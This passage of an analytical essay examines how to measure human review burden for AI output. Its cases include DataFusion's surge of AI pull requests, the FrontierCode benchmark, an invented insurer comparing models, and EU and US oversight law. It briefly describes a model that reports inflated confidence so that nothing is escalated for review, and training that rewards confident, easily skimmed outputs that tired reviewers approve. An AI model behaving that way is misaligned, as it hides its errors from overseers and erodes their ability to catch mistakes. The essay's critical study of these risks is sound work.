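The effect on code authors also depends on the project. In an early 2025 trial by METR, a research group that evaluates AI, experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI. That result is now mainly of historical interest because coding agents have improved so much. A later study by He and colleagues found that pull requests increased by 44% after developers adopted AI in repositories (stores of code) created since 2022. In older repositories, the increase was 12% and not statistically significant. He and colleagues consider this consistent with METR's result, since the developers in that trial worked on mature projects.

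### DataFusion's 500 open pull requests

A company can move staff from coding to review, but an open-source project depends on whoever volunteers. Apache DataFusion, a tool for querying data, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. Lamb, who helps maintain it, reports that the number of accounts submitting their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours.

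A backlog like this can grow from a small daily shortfall, as the queueing formula for moderators would predict. If the backlog took six weeks to grow from 300 to 500, DataFusion received only about five more pull requests a day than it closed.

Before AI, Lamb saw the work behind a pull request as a sign of some commitment, and felt that anyone who had learned the project's code and procedures deserved a careful reply. In effect, maintainers used an author's effort to decide where to direct their attention. A short prompt can now produce a pull request that looks much the same, so a pull request is much weaker evidence of effort.

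The maintainers responded with several new rules:

- **A limit on open work:** Contributors without permission to merge code may have only three pull requests open at a time, not counting drafts.
- **Human oversight:** The project asks AI agents to submit work only if a person is meaningfully supervising them, and closes unsupervised submissions sooner.
- **Faster closure:** A script identifies authors with unusually many pull requests. Maintainers close these authors' submissions more readily if review comments go unanswered or the replies are unedited AI output.
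- **Tests at the contributor's expense:** Automated tests now run on the contributor's own computing allowance. Test jobs had waited more than seven hours to start on some days, and the change cut the project's test times to minutes.

These rules shift some of the work back to the people who create it. The limit of three should also make contributors choose their most useful changes. But the limit applies per account, so 167 accounts with three pull requests each would still fill a queue of 500. Lamb says the number of open pull requests is still climbing.

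Lamb also asks for changes more often, including on pull requests that someone has already approved, because some maintainers seem to approve whatever a coding agent approves. In one case, the original tests and code had more than 1,200 lines, while the version DataFusion merged had 191 and made the change in behaviour easy to see. This took extra rounds of review, but later readers of the code will have much less to check.

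Another open-source project, Pi, restricts submissions more severely. According to *The Final Bottleneck*, its maintainers automatically close pull requests from anyone they don't already trust, and sometimes take "vacations" from pull requests. This saves them time, but they may miss good fixes from strangers. They could estimate how many they miss by reading a random sample of the automatically closed pull requests.

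### Would a maintainer merge it?

Most coding benchmarks check whether a model's code passes tests. FrontierCode, from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, assesses whether the change is good enough to merge. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task.

They also wrote the grading criteria. Some are blocking criteria, which Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes as problems that would make a maintainer stop a change during review. A solution that fails any of these scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of all the criteria. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the previous version's criteria as covering correct behaviour, damage to existing features, clean style and the project's own conventions.

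The new version puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, a user may report a bug in one place when the same bug exists in another. A model that fixes only the reported bug may pass a test based on the report, but the maintainer would have to find the other one and send the work back.

In Cognition's October results, which predate Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 45.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and the open-weight Kimi K3 at 17.7%. These aren't merge rates, because a mergeable solution can lose points on the other criteria. A solution that fails a blocking criterion scores zero, and no solution can score above 100%, so if tasks are weighted equally, Opus 5.5 must have met the blocking criteria in at least 45.5% of its attempts.

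The standard may be higher than the one real projects apply. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project adopted, and Cognition's checks often found subtle problems in the originals. In one case, an AI agent found that the project's version had a security vulnerability, which Cognition reported to the maintainer. A real maintainer might therefore have merged some of the solutions that score zero, because the flaw was tolerable or because nobody noticed it.

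Mergeability reflects reviewer burden better than a test result does, because each blocking problem a reviewer finds probably means another round of work. But it doesn't measure how long the reviewer takes to find the problem. A patch that breaks the program immediately and one with a flaw that takes an hour to find both score zero. A change of 191 lines and one of 1,200 could both get full marks. Cognition publishes the average dollar cost of each model's attempts, and it could add review time by timing maintainers as they decide whether to merge a sample of those attempts.

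## What should a report contain, and what speaks against it?

Adding review time to a coding benchmark would be a good start, but review time alone favours a model that never flags its work for review. A report on reviewer burden also needs to state how much review is required to reach several reliability targets, what share of errors reviewers catch, and which errors go undetected. It should also describe the reviewers, because an experienced claims handler may find an error in 4 minutes that a trainee would miss in 10.

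### A report for two invented models

Suppose the insurer is considering a rival to its current model. Every figure in this example is invented. Both models get 96% of 10,000 daily claims right. The current model escalates claims when its confidence is below 90%, while the rival gives every claim a confidence of 99% and so never escalates. The insurer runs both on past claims with known answers, then tries each for 20 working days. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

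| | Current model | Rival model |
|---|---|---|
| Review needed for 96% reliability | 0% of claims | 0% of claims |
| Review needed for 97% | 3.8% | 31% |
| Review needed for 98% | 16% | 63% |
| Review needed for 99% | 70% | 94% |
| Claims escalated per day in the trial | 500 | 0 |
| Minutes per review | Median 2.5, mean 4, slowest tenth above 9 | No reviews |
| Catch rate | 80% (71% to 87%) at 83 reviews per person per day | No reviews |
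| Errors that reviewers missed, per day | 30 (18 to 49) | No reviews |
| Errors released without review, per day | 250 (190 to 330) | 400 (320 to 500) |
| Error rate at 99% confidence or more | 0.75% (0.2% to 2.2%) | 4.0% (3.2% to 5.0%) |
| Audits and seeded errors, minutes per day | 590 | 570 |
| Reviewers and auditors | Six claims handlers with at least three years' experience | The same six |

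An organisation that looked only at escalations or reviewer minutes would choose the rival, which scores zero on both. The two models also look equal at a target of 96%, because both reach it without review.

The difference is clear at higher targets such as 98%, where reviewers have to correct 200 of the 400 daily errors. At a catch rate of 80%, they need to see 250 errors to do that. The current model's 1,600 least confident claims include that many. The rival gives every claim the same confidence score, so the insurer would have to pick claims at random and review 6,250 to see 250 errors. At 4 minutes per claim, the insurer would need about 69 reviewers with the rival, compared with 18 with the current model.

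The error rate among high-confidence claims shows that the rival is overconfident, even without these targets. It is wrong on 4% of claims at 99% confidence, when it should be wrong on about 1%. Switching to it would save 2,000 minutes of review a day but let through 120 more errors (400 instead of 280). By Lijo's break-even measure, the switch saves time only if correcting a wrong decision takes less than about 17 minutes.

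The table probably favors the rival more than a real test would. It assumes that reviewers would still catch 80% of errors if only 4% of the claims in their queue were wrong, compared with 30% in the current queue. It also uses estimated review rates, whereas a real report should include only thresholds that pass a held-out test like READY's.

The released errors come from an audit of 1,900 claims per model. For the current model, auditors found 3 errors among 400 high-confidence claims and 47 among the other 1,500.

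### What others have proposed

Three proposals from 2026 cover much of the same ground, although each has a different purpose:

| | Lijo | Reid and colleagues | Mitchell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Test claims that AI saves time | Keep the review of AI agents within people's capacity | Keep people able to oversee agents |
| Time | Whole task with and without AI, plus checking time if recorded | Time per item, approvals per hour, age of the queue | Whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same |
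| Missed errors | Blind audit of finished work | Seeded errors at the load reviewers really face | Planted errors and later re-examination of decisions |
| Response | Compare the break-even cost with the real cost of an error | Slow or pause agents, or add reviewers | Breaks, rotation or retraining |

In a ten-point checklist for published studies, Lijo recommends using observed times, since the developers in METR's early 2025 trial misjudged their own speedup by about 40 percentage points. Lijo also recommends stating which average a headline figure uses. When Lijo reanalysed METR's data, AI made the typical task 19% slower but raised total hours by 24%, mostly because times varied more with AI. The insurer's median of 2.5 minutes and mean of 4 minutes differ for a similar reason.

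Under the checklist, a report should also use statistics that allow for differences between workers. In one of Lijo's simulations, with 16 workers, intervals that ignored these differences contained the true value only 88% of the time, not the intended 95%. The insurer's interval for its catch rate also ignores these differences. It treats 100 seeded errors as independent, although only six people reviewed them, so it is probably too narrow.

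A report should take particular care in claiming that some kinds of task need no review, because a kind can pass an audit by luck. Suppose a model is 80% reliable on every kind of task, and an operator audits ten drafts of each kind and exempts any kind with at least nine right. Lijo calculates that 37.6% of the kinds would pass, and that these would appear 93% reliable. The operator can avoid this overestimate by using half of the audits to choose the exemptions and the other half to measure reliability.

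*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, makes the most direct proposal for limiting reviewers' workload. It recommends that an organisation set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, with separate limits for different levels of risk. Besides the measures in the table, the organisation would track how often agents escalate and how often reviewers overrule them. With such a limit, the insurer would know that its six reviewers couldn't take on the 1,600 daily escalations needed for 98% reliability.

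Reid and colleagues also suggest a test that uses real past cases. Experts with plenty of time establish the right answer, and the organisation then compares it with what reviewers decide at their normal pace. This could show how much time pressure reduces reviewers' accuracy, and the cases would be more realistic than most seeded errors. Under the framework, reviewers of agents that work together try to reconstruct what happened in a finished job. A reviewer who can't do so probably couldn't have intervened at the right moment.

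Mitchell and colleagues focus more on the reviewers. They would track whether reviewers look for more evidence as the stakes rise, and would have them regularly do the underlying task without AI to keep up their skills. They also want organisations to drop productivity targets that discourage careful review, and to make sure reviewers don't benefit from approving the output.

Reid and colleagues' measures are mainly for the organisation that runs the agents, so adopting them wouldn't by itself give outsiders anything to compare. Lijo's measures are for publication, but they compare a workflow with and without AI. READY's range of targets allows a comparison that Lijo's measures don't, of how much review two models need for the same reliability.

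### One model, many workplaces

Reviewer burden depends on who does the reviewing, what they are checking and how many outputs there are, so a developer can't give one figure for a model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says that no review-time threshold applies everywhere, and that a percentage is not a usable policy without the expected number of cases people will have to review. An escalation rate of 5% means 500 reviews a day for the insurer and 500,000 for a company with 10 million outputs a day.

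For the invented models, the number of claims that must be escalated depends heavily on how well reviewers catch errors. If reviewers caught 60% of the errors they saw instead of 80%, they would need to see 333 of the 400 errors to reach 98% reliability. The rival would then have to escalate 83% of claims, and the current model perhaps half. Neither could reach 99%, because reviewers would miss 160 errors even if they checked every claim.

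A developer and its customers could each supply part of the report. The developer can test how well the model's confidence separates right outputs from wrong ones on a stated set of tasks, then publish escalation rates for several levels of reviewer accuracy. Customers can add their own volume, review times and the share of errors their reviewers catch. The developer's figures would be wrong for a customer whose work is very different from those tasks, but benchmark scores have the same limitation.

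### How companies could game the figures

A company that publishes its reviewer minutes has an incentive to shift the checking to other people. Suppose the insurer stops escalating 500 claims a day and asks customers to check the drafts instead. The insurer's review time falls from 2,000 minutes a day to zero, but if each customer spends 10 minutes, customers spend 5,000 minutes in total. The report should therefore count everyone's checking time, including customers' and contractors', even if the company can only estimate some of it.

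Splitting each review into two shorter ones would halve the median time without saving any work. A company could also plant only obvious errors, or test its best reviewers on a quiet morning. Mitchell and colleagues warn that measures of reviewers' behaviour are subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less useful once people are rewarded for improving it. California's disengagement counts had this problem.

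The best defence against cheating is to publish several figures that are hard to manipulate all at once. If a company cuts escalations without improving the model, more errors get through, and a random audit should find them. Reporting total review minutes per 1,000 outputs would expose a company that splits one review into several to make each look shorter. But the company could still define errors narrowly or choose a lenient auditor, so an outsider should draw the sample and check some of the decisions.

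Training models to reduce review time is a subtler risk. Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve outputs too readily and developers treat those approvals as evidence of success. Further training could then favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Rewarding a model for short reviews might have a similar result, so minutes per review are safer as a published measure than as a training target.

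The company can also use the same data for workplace surveillance. The insurer's report needs only group figures, so the company could keep individual reviewers' results out of performance assessments. But with only six reviewers, managers might still be able to work out who got which results.

### The cost of testing people

Trials with people are expensive, and a new model may replace the one under test before the results appear. METR's trial covered 246 tasks by 16 developers. Lijo estimates that a trial of this size could reliably detect only effects of about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% effect would take about 1,350 tasks, or about 88 developers if each did as many tasks as those in METR's trial. Asking every AI developer to run such a trial for every release would be unreasonable.

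Most of the data in the invented report can be collected without a separate trial, because the reviews happen anyway and software can record how long they take. The audits and seeded errors add 590 minutes a day, or about 197 hours over the 20 days. At $30 an hour, that is $5,900, compared with $20,000 for the reviews themselves. The extra cost is substantial, but this much checking is enough to detect a large difference like the one between these models. A smaller organisation could spread the audits over several months, if neither the model nor the work changed much in that time.

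AI reviewers can help with preliminary tests. Lijo's experiment on over-trust used 540 sessions and would have cost $9.27 at list prices. A developer could use similar tests to find review instructions that fail badly before paying people to try the rest. However, these tests can't measure the human catch rate.

After a model update, the insurer could repeat the test on past claims within days. The old catch rate and review times may no longer apply, because the new model may make different mistakes that are harder to spot. A small set of new seeded errors would at least reveal a large change.

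### Rare disasters

An average can look good while the most serious errors go unnoticed. Suppose an ordinary wrong decision costs the insurer $1,000, and one claim in 100,000 leads to a mistaken payment of $5 million. With 280 escaped errors per 10,000 claims, ordinary errors cost an average of $28 per claim, and the rare $5 million payments add an average of $50 per claim. An audit of 1,900 claims has only about a 2% chance of including one of those payments.

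A larger audit is impractical. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 requires about 300,000 clean audits, which would take 30,000 hours at 6 minutes each.

I think this objection is largely correct, and the report should state which kinds of failure its audits are too small to detect. It can still describe the safeguards against them. Reid and colleagues recommend that low-risk, reversible actions go through automatically, while a person reviews those that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to have a large effect. The insurer could require a person to approve every payment above $100,000, whatever the model's confidence, and plant errors among those payments to measure separately how many the reviewers catch.

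The number of serious failures matters as well as the rate. Naito argues that where errors can cause severe harm, society's tolerance depends on the total number of consequential failures. Readers can estimate that total if a report includes volume, but an organisation still needs to search deliberately for dangerous failures before release.

### When AI does the reviewing

Human review time may matter less as automated reviewers improve. The automated check in Claude Code already blocks many more dangerous commands than the testers refused. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) argues that AI agents could soon take over many of the reviews that large organisations carry out before buying or releasing software. It distinguishes completing a review from drafting one for a person to redo.

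The same paper says that automation reduces human work only if the remaining work stays within a limit that an organisation can calculate. That work includes handling exceptions, verifying and correcting the AI's decisions, and supporting the system. Suppose an AI reviewer settles 400 of the insurer's 500 escalated claims and passes on the 100 hardest, which take people 12 minutes each, or 1,200 minutes in total. If audits take another 360 minutes, corrections 300 and support 240, people spend 2,100 minutes, slightly more than the original 2,000, even though they review 80% fewer claims.

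Naito adds that an AI system that checks other AI systems must itself be verified. If a person remains accountable but approves whatever the AI reviewer accepts, no person has reviewed the output. Reid and colleagues also warn that an AI judge can make the same kinds of mistake as the system it evaluates.

Some review, by people or models, may be unnecessary. In one of Lijo's tests, Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted 20 financial briefs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked every figure and found nothing to correct. Using both models cost 2.2 times as much as using Sonnet alone and took 3.2 times as long, and the final briefs had no errors either way.

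Lijo had a program check 140 of Haiku's drafts against company filings, and it found no errors. If the drafts count as independent, this puts the error rate below about 2.1%. At the prices Lijo set for checks and mistakes, a full review was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%, so skipping it was reasonable. However, the drafts covered only 20 sets of filings, so the evidence is weaker than 140 independent tests would provide.

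This is a strong argument for letting human minutes per output fall, perhaps close to zero where audits are clean. People would then spend most of their time on audits and difficult cases, so the report would consist mainly of figures on those. Someone still has to measure escaped errors, because otherwise the reports on an excellent model and on the insurer's overconfident rival would both show no review.

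### What the law requires

The EU's rules on human oversight don't yet apply to high-risk AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets a start date of December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as remote biometric identification, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Systems on the market before the date that applies to them generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

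The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, detect problems, override its outputs and stop it. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias. These measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no maximum workload, minimum review time or required catch rate. Its only number concerns remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A two-reviewer requirement is also a poor guide to how many errors the reviewers catch, particularly if both have seen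 the system's answer.

Technical standards could make the requirement more specific. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, is available so far. The others are still in development. Delays to these standards were one reason for postponing the rules.

California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most advanced models. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send state officials summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The law also provides for incident reports and protects whistleblowers. No duty in the summary involves a figure on human review.

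New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027 (New York State Senate, 2026). The bill amending it, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), lists what a developer must publish with a new model, including its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, say how much outside evaluators were involved, and explain how they manage the risk of a model evading oversight during internal use. The list doesn't include escalation rates, review times or catch rates.

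Both state laws mention human oversight in their definitions of catastrophic risk. The New York bill's definition covers a model that carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person committed it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An analysis by the California State Assembly quotes the same phrase from SB 53. Neither definition specifies how much checking makes oversight meaningful, so a company can't tell from them whether a reviewer who approves almost everything would count.
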